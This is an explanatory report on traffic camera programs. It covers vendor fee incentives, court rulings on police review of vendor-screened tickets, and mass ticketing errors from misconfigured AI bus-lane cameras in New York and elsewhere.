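Some cities want a flat fee but worry that a camera that produces few tickets will cost more than it brings in. A cost-neutral contract removes that risk by capping the vendor's fee at the revenue from fines. Suppose the fee is $5,000 a month and each paid ticket brings the city $100. The vendor receives $3,000 if drivers pay 30 tickets, and the full $5,000 if they pay 50 or more.

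Below the cap, the vendor receives all of the money from each additional ticket, even though the arrangement looks like a flat fee. In the example, the vendor receives $100 for the 31st ticket, five times the fee in Phoenix, and nothing for the 51st. It therefore has the strongest incentive to find more violations at the cameras where drivers commit the fewest.

A clause in Fullerton, California's contract with Nestor, a red-light camera vendor, allowed the parties to renegotiate the fee if it exceeded the program's revenue. In *People v. Franco* (2008), the appellate division of the Orange County Superior Court held that the clause broke California's ban on tying a vendor's pay to tickets or revenue.

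### When a doubtful ticket is worth sending

A simple model illustrates how large a penalty must be to offset a per-ticket fee. Every number except the fee is invented. Suppose a vendor employee is reviewing a candidate violation that may be wrong.

- f is the fee the vendor earns if the ticket is paid.
- q is the chance that the item becomes a paid ticket.
- e is the chance that it is wrong.
- d is the chance that someone discovers the error, if there is one.
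- L is what the vendor then has to pay in penalties and refunds.

By forwarding the item, the vendor can expect to gain q·f and to lose e·d·L. Withholding it makes financial sense only if

L > q·f ÷ (e·d).

With the $20 fee from Phoenix and q = 0.7, e = 0.3 and d = 0.05, the vendor expects to gain $14 by forwarding the item. The item has a 30% chance of being wrong, and an error has a 5% chance of being caught, so the vendor's expected loss is 1.5% of the penalty L. The vendor would do better by rejecting the item only if L exceeded about $933.

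Changing one assumption at a time gives very different results:

| Assumption changed | Penalty needed |
|---|---|
| None | $933 |
| Half of errors come to light, instead of 5% | $93 |
| The fee is $7, as proposed in Northglenn | $327 |
| The fee is 45% of a $250 fine | $5,250 |
| Each forwarded item costs the vendor $8 to process | $400 |

Raising the chance of discovery from 5% to 50% cuts the necessary penalty by 90%. An agency that regularly rechecks a sample of approved tickets can therefore set modest penalties instead of the very large ones it would need if it waited for drivers to complain. For a vendor over Maryland's 5% limit, L would have been $60 on a $40 ticket, made up of $20 in damages and the $40 refund. At Phoenix's fee, a penalty of that size would make withholding worthwhile only if at least 78% of the errors were discovered.

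The model leaves out the possibility of losing the whole contract, which can cost a vendor far more than any fine for a single ticket. It also assumes that employees calculate the company's profit on each item, which few people do. The incentive probably operates through management. A company that earns money on each ticket can assign fewer people to screening or reward staff for speed, and wrong tickets will then get through even if nobody intends to send them.

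### When the agency gains too

Penalties and audits rely on the agency wanting fewer wrong tickets than the vendor does. If the agency has to deal with complaints about bad cases the vendor forwards, it has a good reason to write a stricter contract and enforce it.

The city and the vendor may both gain from more tickets, while the driver bears the consequences of errors. Suppose a driver pays a $100 ticket that was wrong, and $20 goes to the vendor. The city keeps up to $80, depending on the state's share. In Phoenix, a driver who simply pays also gets three points on the license, and eight points can lead to a suspension. Unless the driver objects, neither the city nor the vendor loses anything, and looking for the error would cost them both money. A stricter contract doesn't help much here, because the city would have to enforce it against its own financial interest.

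Baltimore's officials worried about losing revenue from fines in 2013. Phoenix's staff recommended spending any surplus on road safety, which is better than general spending but still gives the streets department a larger budget when there are more tickets. The check has to come from someone whose budget doesn't depend on fines, such as an independent auditor or a court.

Drivers have begun to sue vendors and agencies together. On September 8, 2026, a law firm announced a class action against the town of Greenwich, Connecticut, and its speed-camera vendor, Blue Line Solutions, according to Greenwich Free Press' *Class Action Lawsuit Filed against Town of Greenwich and Speed Camera Vendor*. In December, Satterfield (2026), in *Is speed-camera firm itching to fleece us?*, reported on a lawsuit alleging that money motivates an automated speed-enforcement firm. Even if the allegation is true,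 it does not establish that any ticket was wrong, since every vendor wants to make money. Evidence of harm would have to come from the tickets, such as a higher error rate among cases that earned the company a fee.

### Montgomery County: a flat fee with penalties nobody used

The usual remedy for these incentives is a flat fee with deductions for poor service. In March 2022 Montgomery County signed such a contract, valued at $100 million, for its speed and red-light cameras. The vendor receives $5,995 a month for each speed camera in operation. In 2023 the county paid $5.8 million for more than 90 of them.

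The contract allowed the county to pay less if the cameras worked less than 95% of the time on average, or if fewer than 90% of the events they captured produced a ticket the police could use. The second rate excluded false triggers, events that were not violations and factors outside the vendor's control. If that rate was 85% in a given month, the county could withhold 5% of that month's payment.

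The county's police never checked that rate, according to the Montgomery County Office of the Inspector General's *Review of the Automated Traffic Enforcement Unit’s Oversight of Speed Camera Functionality* (2025). The inspector general calculated it from a report available in the vendor's own system. The rate ranged from 22% in January 2023 to 68% in October, and averaged about 44%. January's shortfall of 68 percentage points would have entitled the county to keep about $326,000 of a $479,394 invoice. Over the year, the deductions would have totaled about $2.55 million, or 44% of everything the county paid.

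A rate of 44% means that 56% of the events that should have produced usable tickets did not. It does not measure how many of the tickets that went out were wrong, which the inspector general did not test. The finding is about supervision. The county had negotiated a strong penalty and had the figures it needed to apply it, but nobody checked those figures.

Other checks were weak too. Half of the 12 monthly invoices had no sign that anyone had confirmed the number of cameras. From January to June the vendor billed for exactly 91 cameras each month, although the number in operation should have varied. A manager said the vendor repaired cameras quickly, but had no records to support this. The computer system was missing results for 17% of the daily self-tests that Maryland law requires. The inspector general found paper logs for a sample of these, but some had wrong dates or missing signatures.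 Courts accept the logs as evidence that a camera was working, so these gaps could matter to a driver who contests a ticket.

The police agreed to write procedures for all of this by June 2025. But if they start to enforce the 90% target, they may bring back part of the incentive that a flat fee is supposed to remove. One percentage point of the December 2023 invoice was worth about $5,900. If 50,000 events had counted toward the rate that month, one point would have been 500 tickets. Each additional ticket would then have saved the vendor about $12, in effect a per-ticket payment more than half the size of the one in Phoenix.

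The inspector general calculated the rate from the number of cases the vendor presented to the police. If the county does the same, the vendor can improve its score by forwarding doubtful cases, whether or not the police reject them. The vendor could also attribute more of its own rejections to false triggers or factors outside its control, which removes them from the calculation. To prevent this, the county would need to count only tickets that the police approve, and check a sample of the approvals and the labels.

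A flat fee also leaves the vendor with a reason to want more cameras, as Redflex did in Chicago, and it did not stop Verra from wrongly rejecting speeding cases in New York. Flat fees therefore don't guarantee careful work. But we can't tell from these examples which kind of contract leads to fewer wrong tickets, because the cities also differed in their equipment, laws and the way auditors measured errors.

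A fairer comparison would follow the same cameras through a change of contract. Maryland's ban on per-ticket payment makes this possible. A researcher could recheck random samples of tickets from before and after each county's change, and use counties that already paid a flat fee to account for other trends. Counting tickets would not be enough, since a fall in their number could mean fewer wrong tickets, fewer speeding drivers or less effort by the vendor.

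### The case for paying by the ticket

Vendors and cities have reasonable arguments for these contracts. Looking up a car's owner, mailing the ticket and collecting the fine all cost money, so a vendor that handles 100,000 tickets has higher costs than one that handles 10,000. In Phoenix, the vendor may also have to send someone to the driver's door. A small city that signs a flat-fee contract has to guess the number of tickets in advance, and may pay for work that isn't needed.

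Revenue sharing also lets a city start a program without spending anything, and the vendor takes on the risk that a camera will issue few tickets. The City of Phoenix expected to pay about $10,000 per camera location for a 30-day warning period, when there would be no fines to cover the costs. A poor town that had to pay such sums all year might go without cameras and their safety benefits. NPR's *As speed cameras spread to more states, so does the backlash* (2026) contrasts safety advocates' case for cameras with the view of Carlos Acosta, a retired employee of the Miami-Dade Sheriff's Office who received two school-zone tickets and called the cameras "a money grab". The same program can improve safety and also be used to raise money.

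Per-ticket payment also gives the vendor a reason to keep its cameras working. A vendor that earned $20 a ticket would probably have noticed Chicago's broken right-turn detector much sooner, because it would have lost income.

The most common reassurance is that the police, not the vendor, decide who gets a ticket, which is a good answer if police review is meaningful. In New Orleans, where the vendor earned a fee for each paid ticket, officers often decided so fast that only the vendor's screening could have been careful.

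The argument about costs is sound, but it supports a different kind of fee. A city could pay the vendor a small sum for every event the vendor's staff examine, whether they forward or reject it. The vendor would cover its costs and lose nothing by rejecting a doubtful case. It might then want its cameras to capture more events, so the city would have to control the trigger settings and refuse to pay for obvious false alarms. The city could pay a separate fee for mailing and collection, set close to what that work costs.

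### Laws against per-ticket payment

Several states besides Maryland restrict these contracts. California's Vehicle Code bars payment based on the number of tickets or a percentage of revenue in red-light camera contracts signed since 2004. The state's 2023 law allowing speed cameras in six cities contains a similar ban. Illinois requires cities to base payment on the value of the equipment and services, regardless of tickets or revenue. Colorado has a comparable rule for camera equipment.

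San Francisco's contract shows that a vendor will accept a contract without per-ticket fees. The city's transportation agency, SFMTA, chose Verra from three bidders, for at most $7,425,000 over six years. That is at most $3,125 per month for each of the city's 33 speed cameras, close to the fixed fee Verra receives in Phoenix, where it also gets $20 per ticket. Verra does less work in San Francisco in one respect, because it doesn't have to serve drivers in person, but the comparison suggests that a ban on per-ticket fees need not make cameras much more expensive.

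The wording of a ban determines which payments it covers. A rule that covers only equipment still allows a charge on each ticket the vendor processes, like the $7 in Northglenn. A rule against basing pay on the number of tickets may miss a cost-neutral clause unless it also mentions revenue, as California's does. Minimum issuance rates like Montgomery County's are harder to classify, because the agency presents them as a measure of quality. A legislature that wants to remove the incentive could use a simpler test and check whether each contract would pay the vendor more if its staff approved one more doubtful case.

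On November 3, 2026, 61% of Arizona voters approved Proposition 319, according to ABC15's *Arizona voters will decide the future of photo enforcement cameras* (2026). The measure bans cameras that enforce speed limits and traffic signals, except where a local government signed a contract before December 31, 2026, according to a summary by the Arizona House of Representatives. Those governments must ask their own voters for permission at the next general election and, under the text published by the Arizona Legislature, again every ten years. Phoenix already has a contract, so it will need its voters' permission to keep its program.

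## Court rulings on who must decide that a driver broke the law

Police approval is supposed to protect drivers from vendors that earn more when they send more tickets. But vendors also screen the images, print the tickets and mail them, so drivers have asked courts how much of this work a city may hand over. Florida's courts took up this question in several cases between 2014 and 2020, all involving the vendor American Traffic Solutions (ATS), now called Verra Mobility.

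Florida's red-light camera law, the Mark Wandall Traffic Safety Act of 2010, lets only a trained traffic infraction enforcement officer issue a citation. It also allows a city's agent to "review" the camera's information beforehand, but it doesn't define "review."

### The officer's click in Hollywood, Florida

Eric Arem received a red-light notice from Hollywood, Florida. ATS's staff had looked at the images first. Under the contract, they made the "initial determination" of whether an image met the legal requirements and would let the city prove its case. If they decided that it didn't, nobody processed it further. In Arem's case, a city officer viewed what ATS had sent and clicked a button marked "Accept".

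That click was the officer's only step. ATS's computers then mailed the notice, according to McCorkell of CBS News. When Arem did not respond, they generated a uniform traffic citation, the document that opens a court case, and added the officer's electronic signature and badge number. ATS mailed the citation and sent its data to the court without the officer ever seeing it. FlaglerLive, a local news site, reported that a notice cost $158, rising to $264 once it became a citation.

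A county judge dismissed Arem's red light camera citation. Florida's Fourth District Court of Appeal first sided with the city but reversed itself on rehearing, according to Rumberger's *New Red Light Camera Case Stops More than Just Traffic*. Its final ruling, City of Hollywood v. Arem (October 2014), held that only officers may decide whom to prosecute. ATS, the city's camera vendor, chose which images the officer saw and produced the citation, while the officer "merely acquiesces in the vendor's decision". The court concluded that the city had delegated its police power (the government's authority to enforce the law) to a private company without the legislature's permission, so the citation was void from the start.

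The court had little evidence about whether the officer's review was nominal, although its ruling sounds like a finding that it was. Judge Wallace (2016), in *City of Oldsmar v. Trinh*, noted that apparently nobody from ATS had testified about how the screening worked. The judges seem to have inferred the officer's passivity from the contract and the order of the steps. The accounts of the case mention no evidence of how long officers looked at the images or how often they rejected one.

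ATS had contracts in about 60 Florida communities, so the ruling worried many city officials. Jon Netts, the mayor of Palm Coast, told FlaglerLive that the best advice might now be "don't pay your fine and it goes away", which hardly seemed fair to him.

### Jimenez and the sorting rules

In 2016, two other appeal courts approved nearly the same workflow. One case came from Aventura, also near Miami. The city's 2008 contract with ATS contained the wording that later troubled the court in Arem, but the city replaced that wording in July 2010. Under the new wording, ATS could hold back only images that "clearly fail to establish" a violation, and only a city employee could decide to issue a ticket.

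Aventura also gave ATS written rules for sorting images, mostly chosen from options ATS had suggested. For example, the city could define the start of an intersection as the painted stop line, the crosswalk, the extended line of the curb or whichever of these the tires reached first. It chose the stop line. Each month ATS's staff put about 5,000 images in a queue for the police and 3,000 in another that the police did not review for tickets. They sent all close calls to the police, under the motto "when in doubt, send it out".

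Luis Torres Jimenez had received a ticket in Aventura for turning right on red where a sign prohibited it. He didn't deny the turn but argued that the whole program was illegal. Judge Logue (2016), in *State Ex Rel. City of Aventura v. Jimenez*, upheld the program because it met four conditions:

- The contract, the city's rules and actual practice left the vendor essentially no discretion.
- The vendor passed every close call to the police.
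- A police officer decided whether there was probable cause and whether to issue a ticket.
- That decision was "a full, professional review" by an identified officer who did not merely go along with the vendor.

The last condition comes close to requiring meaningful review. Logue had two pieces of evidence that it had been met. Officer Jeanette Castro, who approved the ticket, explained in court that the video showed the car turning after the light had been red for 5.7 seconds, despite a sign prohibiting the turn. The trial court had also found that Aventura's officers approved only 65% to 70% of the images they reviewed, which Logue took as proof that they were not rubber-stamping them.

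The other case came from Oldsmar, near Tampa, where officers rejected about half of the images ATS sent them. Wallace doubted that Hollywood's workflow was very different and simply disagreed with the Arem ruling.

In Jimenez v. State (2018), the Florida Supreme Court resolved the conflict by holding that a vendor may review images "for any purpose short of making the probable cause determination". A city may therefore have its vendor sort images under written guidelines, as long as a trained officer then decides whether there is probable cause and whether to issue a citation. The court rejected Arem to the extent that it conflicted with this holding.

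Justice Canady, joined by two other justices, went further in a separate opinion in *Luis Torres Jimenez v. State of Florida, etc*. In his view, the details of the city's relationship with its vendor did not matter. A city could let the vendor screen images however it liked, as long as only officers issued citations.

### What a Florida officer must do after Jimenez

The officer's legal duties are short:

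- The officer must have the training and employment that the statute requires.
- The officer must determine from the evidence whether there is probable cause, meaning reasonable grounds to believe that the driver committed the violation.
- The officer must decide whether to issue the ticket, which in these programs means clicking "accept" under a personal login.

Florida's Ninth Judicial Circuit Court upheld the dismissal of a ticket because the state had not proved that the officer who issued it was qualified (*Order Affirming Final Judgment of Dismissal*, 2013).

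The officer doesn't have to look at the images the vendor held back, to print or mail anything, or to see the finished citation. The Florida Supreme Court set no minimum review time and did not consider how many wrong tickets officers approved. Its account of the facts repeated the approval rate and the remark about rubber stamps, but its holding does not include Logue's requirement of a full, professional review. A driver who could prove that an officer clicked without looking might still argue that the officer determined nothing, but an officer who looked for three seconds, as some did in New Orleans, would probably satisfy the rule.

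The approval rate is weaker evidence than the judges thought, because it doesn't show how many errors the officers missed. The officers did not accept everything, since rejecting 30% to 35% of 5,000 images a month means rejecting 1,500 to 1,750. But because ATS forwarded every doubtful case, many of the rejected images may have been easy to reject.

ATS trained its own staff for one week, supervised them one-on-one for eight weeks, and then audited each person's work 30 times a week. Wallace describes these audits in detail but mentions no comparable check on the police.

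In 2020 a driver named Lee Stein used the sorting rules to contest a ticket from Aventura. He had collected the rules of 16 cities in Miami-Dade County and found that they differed. West Miami asked to see right turns on red made at 10 miles per hour or more, Aventura at 15 or more, and Key Biscayne at 25 or more. A driver who turned illegally at 12 mph might get a ticket in West Miami but not in Aventura. The trial judge asked how drivers were supposed to know this, and dismissed the ticket.

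In *City of Aventura v. Lee Stein*, Judge Logue (2020) reversed the decision, reasoning that the rules only governed how the vendor sorted images, while the officer still applied state law to each one. Logue also reasoned that cities could decide how much police time to spend on these cases, and that a driver who had broken the law could not complain that others went unpunished. By the same reasoning, a city could probably change its threshold without announcing it, as Chicago did in 2014.

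### Iowa, California and Missouri

The Iowa Supreme Court reached a similar result on delegation in Behm v. City of Cedar Rapids (2019). Drivers challenged the speed cameras on Interstate 380. They argued that the city had given governmental power to its camera vendor, Gatso, and had violated their right to due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair treatment by the state. The court rejected both arguments. Gatso ran the equipment and processed the images, but a police officer decided whether to issue each ticket. The court also found that the city could reasonably expect cameras to make a dangerous stretch of highway safer. Like the Florida court's ruling, this one did not depend on how many errors the officers caught.

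In People v. Goldsmith (2014), the California Supreme Court considered whether a judge may rely on the camera's output. Carmen Goldsmith contested a red-light ticket from Inglewood. A police investigator testified about how the cameras worked, but no one from Redflex, the vendor, testified. Goldsmith argued that the photographs and the data printed on them were hearsay, meaning out-of-court statements by someone the defense cannot question. The court disagreed because the hearsay rule covers statements by people, and a machine had produced these images and data automatically.

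California law also presumes that a printout accurately represents the images or data stored in a computer. If a driver offers evidence that it doesn't, the prosecution has to prove that the printout is accurate. But the driver needs a reason to doubt the printout, and most drivers have only the ticket and its pictures.

In Tupper v. City of St. Louis (2015), Missouri's highest court struck down the city's presumption that a car's owner had been driving it unless the owner showed otherwise. Only a driver can commit the offense of running a red light, so the city had to prove who was driving. The presumption wrongly left owners to prove their innocence. Most American programs avoid this problem by holding the owner liable regardless of who was driving.

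The same argument succeeded in Florida on March 3, 2026, when Broward County Judge Steven DeLuca dismissed a red-light ticket from the city of Sunrise, according to Carscoops. DeLuca held that these cases are "quasi-criminal", so the government must prove the driver's identity beyond a reasonable doubt, WFTV reported. Under the usual procedure, owners often have to name the driver or complete an affidavit to avoid the fine, according to News4JAX's *A South Florida judge ruled against a red-light camera ticket law* (2026).

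A county judge's order does not bind other courts. But if other courts followed it, the effect on Florida's programs would be severe, because state law defines a red-light camera as one that photographs only the rear of the car. Even a careful reviewer could not identify the driver from those pictures.

### Germany: private measurement and raw data

German courts have limited the role of private companies at an earlier stage, the speed measurement. In November 2019 the Higher Regional Court in Frankfurt upheld the acquittal of a driver accused of speeding in the municipality of Freigericht. An employee of a private company had measured the speed for the municipality. The court held that monitoring traffic is a core task of the state and that the municipality had to use its own staff for it. Under this rule, a ticket would probably be invalid if a private company had measured the speed on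 its own, even if an official later approved the ticket.

In November 2020, the Federal Constitutional Court dealt with a case that had more to do with accuracy. A driver in Bavaria had received a fine and a one-month driving ban for speeding. German courts generally accept a reading from an officially approved, correctly operated device unless the driver can point to a specific error. To look for such an error, the driver asked for the raw measurement data, the stored signals from which the device had calculated the speed. The lower courts refused because the data were not in the case file.

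The driver needed the data to find a specific error, but the courts would not provide the data until the driver had identified one. The Constitutional Court held that the refusal violated the right to a fair trial. Judges may still trust approved devices, but drivers must be able to inspect relevant information that the authorities hold outside the file. Drivers must ask for it in time and say exactly what they want.

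The ruling helps drivers only if the data exist, and some devices delete the raw signals after calculating a speed. In 2019 the constitutional court of the German state of Saarland ruled that courts there could not use readings from a device that did this. In 2023 the Federal Constitutional Court declined to take up complaints from drivers who wanted a similar rule for the whole country. An agency that buys such a device can therefore leave drivers with little to inspect.

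Drivers in Baltimore could make a rough check from time-stamped photographs without filing a lawsuit. Other American drivers have had more difficulty. In a case before Florida's Ninth Judicial Circuit Court, a driver named Facella had been allowed to question the reviewing officer, but not about the guidelines that governed the vendor's work.

### Refunds in Bexar County, Texas

In early 2025 Mark Vojvodich, an elected constable in Bexar County, which includes San Antonio, began using a portable camera with lidar, which measures speed with laser light. His office mailed tickets to drivers without stopping them. Vojvodich said a person reviewed the captured information before the tickets went out (KSAT, *Bexar County constable loses battle to use controversial camera ticketing system*, 2026).

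The county's district attorney, Joe Gonzales, asked the state's attorney general whether this was legal. Attorney General Ken Paxton answered in February 2026 that a constable "lacks authority" to mail speeding tickets from an automated system, according to the official summary published by the Texas Secretary of State. Paxton's reason was that no law allowed it. The opinion left constitutional questions open, GovTech reported, and Vojvodich stopped using the system.

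In June, Bexar County commissioners approved $11,480 in refunds for drivers who had paid speed-camera tickets from February and March 2025, according to the San Antonio Report. Medel (2026) wrote in *Bexar County to pay back tickets issued through unlawful speed-camera system* that officials were also asking how anyone had allowed the program to operate.

Drivers got refunds whether or not their speed readings were right, because the constable had no authority to send the tickets. Baltimore's drivers fared worse, because the city apparently refunded only a small share of its wrong tickets. Drivers whose tickets are lawfully issued but inaccurate usually have to wait until someone finds the error in their own case.

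### Why few tickets become test cases

The cost of a legal challenge keeps most tickets out of higher courts. If a lawyer charges $300 an hour and needs ten hours, fighting a $158 ticket costs $3,000, or about 19 times the fine. An agency can also drop the occasional ticket that might set an unfavorable precedent and lose only $158.

People who bring test cases often have access to legal expertise that ordinary drivers lack. Thomas Filippone, a lawyer, contested a $158 ticket from New Port Richey, Florida, with an 11-page motion and won, according to ABA Journal's *Lawyer Wins Constitutional Challenge to Red-Light Ticket*. Another attorney, Louis Arslanian, represented Arem, Trinh and Stein, working with a firm called The Ticket Clinic on Stein's case. A lawyer with many such clients can reuse a successful argument. The cities and their supporters had even more at stake. Florida's attorney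 general joined the cities' appeals in the Trinh, Jimenez and Stein cases, and ATS and Xerox filed a brief supporting Oldsmar.

Courts have heard much more about authority than about errors, partly because an argument about authority can defeat every ticket in a program, while proof of a false reading defeats only one. The legal standard also differs, as Arslanian (2015) explained on Arem's behalf in *Respondent's Answer Brief on Jurisdiction*. If the proper officer issues a citation with a procedural mistake, the driver has to show that the mistake caused harm. If someone without authority issues the citation, it is void and the court should dismiss it, even if the driver ran the light.

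Jimenez admitted the violation, and Stein did not dispute that the pictures showed probable cause, so neither court examined a wrongly issued ticket. Filippone claimed to have beaten the red light by a split second, but won on the ground that the city had to prove who was driving. The judge therefore did not need to decide whether the camera and its reviewers had made a mistake.

Class actions make it worthwhile to sue over small fines. If 10,000 owners each paid $158, their combined claims come to $1.58 million, enough to pay for lawyers and expert witnesses. Refunds on this scale became a real prospect in Florida in 2014, when the state's Supreme Court held in Masone v. City of Aventura that cities had no power to run their own red-light programs before the 2010 act. Arslanian took this to mean that the cities had to return the money they collected.

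Class actions suit challenges to a city's power to issue tickets, because members of a class need an issue in common. Whether the city had that power has the same answer for every member, while each false speed reading may need its own evidence. Configuration errors are an exception. If a New Orleans school was closed, for example, its calendar could prove all of that day's school-zone tickets there wrong.

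A class action can also reveal data that a single driver would never see. Through discovery, each side in an American lawsuit can usually demand relevant records from the other before trial. Drivers could ask for the time of every officer's decision, the reasons for rejections and a random sample of approved tickets to recheck. A court could then consider how often reviewers caught errors, which the judges in Jimenez had no way of knowing.

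The Florida suits over school-bus and school-zone cameras that LaGrone followed have faced dismissals and delays, which can keep a case from reaching that stage.

### What an officer's final authority is worth

Requiring an officer to make the final decision is still useful, even if it doesn't guarantee careful review. It gives a public official the power to stop a ticket and makes that official answerable for approving one. Officer Castro had to explain under oath why she had approved Jimenez's ticket. If ATS had made the decision, the driver might have had to question an employee in Arizona whose company had an interest in the program.

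Giving officers more time, better evidence or more training helps only if they have the authority to reject what the vendor sends. A city that has signed the decision over to its vendor would first have to renegotiate the contract.

Judges can also enforce the rule easily. They can tell from one case file whether a qualified officer approved the ticket, while measuring a catch rate requires rechecking hundreds of cases and finding someone to pay for it. A traffic court that hears dozens of tickets in a morning can't run an audit for each one.

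The officer's name can make a ticket look more reliable than it is. A driver or judge who sees a badge number may assume that a police officer studied the evidence. Legislatures could reduce this risk by requiring agencies to publish review times and the results of random rechecks, which would give courts something better to rely on than the signature.

Aventura's officers used their authority to reject at least 1,500 images a month that ATS had passed to them. Some of those drivers would presumably have received tickets if ATS had made the final decision. Nobody knows how many, because ATS might have screened images more strictly if it could not send doubtful cases to the police.

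## New York's bus cameras and other wrong settings that passed review

Even a reviewer with full authority to reject a ticket needs a reason to do so, and the pictures don't always show one. In 2024, drivers in New York received about 3,800 wrong tickets from cameras on city buses, although the city says a person reviews every ticket. The known errors were in the map of parking rules and the start date for fines.

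### How a bus detects a blocked lane

The Metropolitan Transportation Authority (MTA), which runs New York's buses and subways, uses the cameras to find cars that stand in a bus lane, block a bus stop or double-park. A start-up called Hayden AI supplied the first thousand or so systems under an $83 million contract.

Each system sits behind the windshield and has two cameras, according to Vision Systems Design's *New York City Uses Mobile Camera System to Catch Vehicles*. One records license plates and the other records a wider video of the scene. A processor on the bus runs the model that recognizes vehicles and locates them. The software then looks up each vehicle's position on a map in which someone has entered the parking rules.

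In Mass Transit's *The New Era of AI-Based Bus Lane Enforcement and Driver Behavior Monitoring*, Charley Territo, Hayden AI's chief growth officer, explained that the company first asks a city for its rules, such as the hours of a bus lane, the size of a bus stop and how long a car may stop there. It attaches those rules to the map and combines the map with the vehicle detections. A candidate violation therefore depends on both the model detecting a vehicle and the rule someone entered for that spot.

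The map needs a lot of detail. According to the City of New York's *MTA bus camera violations*, a bus stop zone begins at the bus stop sign and runs in the direction of the arrows to the next parking sign or, if there is none, to the end of the block. Hayden AI's *Berkeley SkyDeck Demo Day Success* describes software that tracks the camera's position to the centimeter, but that precision doesn't help if the map has the wrong rule for the spot.

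New York adds an automatic check before human review. Drivers may stop briefly in a bus lane to let someone out, so one sighting is weak evidence of a violation. Two buses must record the same car standing in a bus lane for more than five minutes, or at a bus stop or double-parked for more than two and a half minutes (MTA's *Automated Camera Enforcement*). The system then sends the video, images, plate number, location and times to employees of the city's transportation department (NYC DOT), who review them. Fines start at $50 and rise to $250 for repeat violations.

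Reviewers rejected some of the events the cameras recorded. In 2022 and 2023, the bus cameras recorded 500,682 events, and the city issued 229,442 tickets, or 46% of that number, according to NYC DOT's *New York City Bus Lane Camera Enforcement* (2024). But owners contested 14% of the bus-camera tickets and won about 41% of those cases. At the city's fixed bus-lane cameras, owners contested 8% of tickets and won about 19% of those cases. Drivers ticketed for standing may have better defenses than drivers caught moving along a bus lane, so the gap doesn't measure how often reviewers were wrong. It was still a reason to check bus-camera tickets more closely a year before the failure.

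### Wrong tickets on the M79 and Bx35

Two wrong settings caused the 3,800 mistaken tickets on the M79 route in Manhattan and the Bx35 route in the Bronx. The map left out breaks in the M79's bus lane where cars may legally park at certain hours, so more than 870 legally parked vehicles received tickets. The system had also started issuing fines while both routes were still in a 60-day warning period. The remaining 2,900 or so drivers may well have blocked a lane, but they should have received only a warning (NBC New York's *MTA's A.I. bus cameras issue thousands of mistaken parking violations*).

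George Han, a dermatologist who lives on the Upper East Side, exposed the problem after he received about a dozen tickets for parking in legal spots, three of them in one day. He tried to fight them through the official process without much success, then went to the television station WNBC. Rose (2025) reported for NPR in *Transit systems turn to AI-powered cameras to catch drivers* that the letters of apology came after the station's story.

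The error on another driver's ticket was much easier for reviewers to catch. The driver, Johnatan Cuji, pointed out that the photograph on the ticket showed his car parked before the line where the bus lane began. Anyone who compared the car with the road markings had reason to question that ticket. But a car in the bus lane during the warning period looks exactly like a car there a month later. To reject that ticket, a reviewer would have needed the route's launch date and a reason to check it.

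NYC DOT declined to tell NBC New York how its reviewers had missed the legally parked cars, or how many reviewers it has. It said the city's red-light, speed and bus-lane cameras together issue more than 40,000 violations a day. At 30 seconds each, reviewing them would take about 333 hours a day, or the work of 58 people on 40-hour weeks. Without knowing the number of reviewers, outsiders can't estimate how much time each ticket gets.

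The wrong date also disabled the warning period, which might have caught the wrong map. Eugene Resnick, an MTA spokesman, described the period as a "shakeout phase" for finding such glitches. If it had worked, Han would have received a dozen mistaken warnings instead of a dozen fines, and the MTA could have corrected the map before anyone paid.

Territo told Rose that the problems "had nothing to do with the AI or the technology" and called them a configuration issue. That diagnosis is useful, because retraining the model to recognize cars better would have fixed neither error. It is weaker as a defense of the product, because by Territo's own account the company sets up the rules and the map for each city, and the software can't identify a violation without them. An agency that tested only how well the model recognizes vehicles could get excellent results from a system that was ticketing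 legally parked cars.

The MTA voided the tickets, promised refunds and said it had corrected the settings. The program had 1,020 equipped buses at the time of the failure and more than 1,900 by June 2026, when it covered 62 routes, according to MTA's *Automated Camera Enforcement Fines Begin Friday, June 12* (2026). By mid-October it covered 76 routes, seven of which the MTA listed as still in their warning period. Each new route needs its own map and start date, so the agency has many more chances to repeat either mistake. The MTA still assures drivers that a city employee reviews each violation for accuracy.

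Hayden AI's cameras drew similar complaints in the San Francisco Bay Area, where the bus agency AC Transit uses them to enforce bus stops. Parents at a preschool in Alameda received warnings or $110 tickets for parking legally near a stop, including one who had parked almost a block away. AC Transit said that trained law enforcement staff reviewed the evidence. Jean Chen, who wrote the Alameda Post article *AC Transit AI Cameras Issue Tickets Mistakenly*, also got a ticket, for parking in a metered space next to a bus stop. Chen conceded that the car looked illegally parked in the small, grainy photograph. A meter payment record and a new photograph of the street showed that it was parked legally, but reviewers had neither. The agency did not tell the newspaper how many tickets were wrong, and the cause of the errors remains unclear.

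### Los Angeles: what happened after the bus passed

The Los Angeles dispute is harder to judge. In September 2026, Chris Orsi and Sarah Haruko stopped in a downtown bus lane outside a parking garage. They said they were waiting for a pedestrian to pass and for the garage door to open. A bus went by, and about a week later they received a $293 ticket. Fox 11 reported their case in November in *LA couple fights $293 AI bus lane ticket* (Silva, 2026).

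The city's video shows the car standing in the lane, but the couple's dashcam shows it entering the garage immediately after the bus passed. Both recordings can be accurate, since the city's clip covers only part of what happened. City staff review the footage before issuing a fine, but they can't see a turn that the bus didn't record.

It is also unclear whether the ticket was wrong. *LA Bus Lane Camera Ticket* (Song, 2026) reports that California law lets drivers enter a bus lane to turn right or to leave the road under certain conditions. The city may argue that this does not cover waiting in the lane for a door to open. Officials told the couple that their challenge could take six to eight months. Other drivers have complained online. One was waiting to make a legal right turn, while another had stopped to read a parking sign, which is a weaker excuse.

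New York's rule would probably have spared Orsi and Haruko, because a car that enters a garage as soon as the first bus has passed won't be there for a second bus to record. Los Angeles could adopt a similar minimum time, though it would then miss drivers who block a lane for two or three minutes. It could also count tickets by location. If tickets cluster outside garage doors, the rule or the map probably needs to change, regardless of how the hearing officer rules on one couple's ticket.

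The city can afford more careful review. The program issued 146,184 tickets worth $42.8 million in fines in the fiscal year that ended in June 2026, according to The Basin's *LA's bus lane cameras issued $42.8 million in fines last year*. Spending one minute on each ticket would take about 2,400 hours, less than a year and a half of one person's work. An extra traffic officer to review tickets costs about $90,000 a year, according to Rubio-Cornejo's city memo *Automated Bus Lane Enforcement Program Proposed Spending Plan* (2026). But spending longer on the same short clip would not show reviewers where the car went after the clip ended.

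The program is expanding to the city's smaller DASH buses. Warnings from their cameras began in November, and fines start on January 2, 2027 (Linton, 2026, *DASH Buses to Begin Bus Stop/Bus Lane Camera Enforcement Next Week*).

### Other errors that arrived in batches

Several other programs have recently had to cancel large numbers of tickets at once. Some of the errors were in the paperwork, road signs or billing, but they had the same effect as a wrong camera setting.

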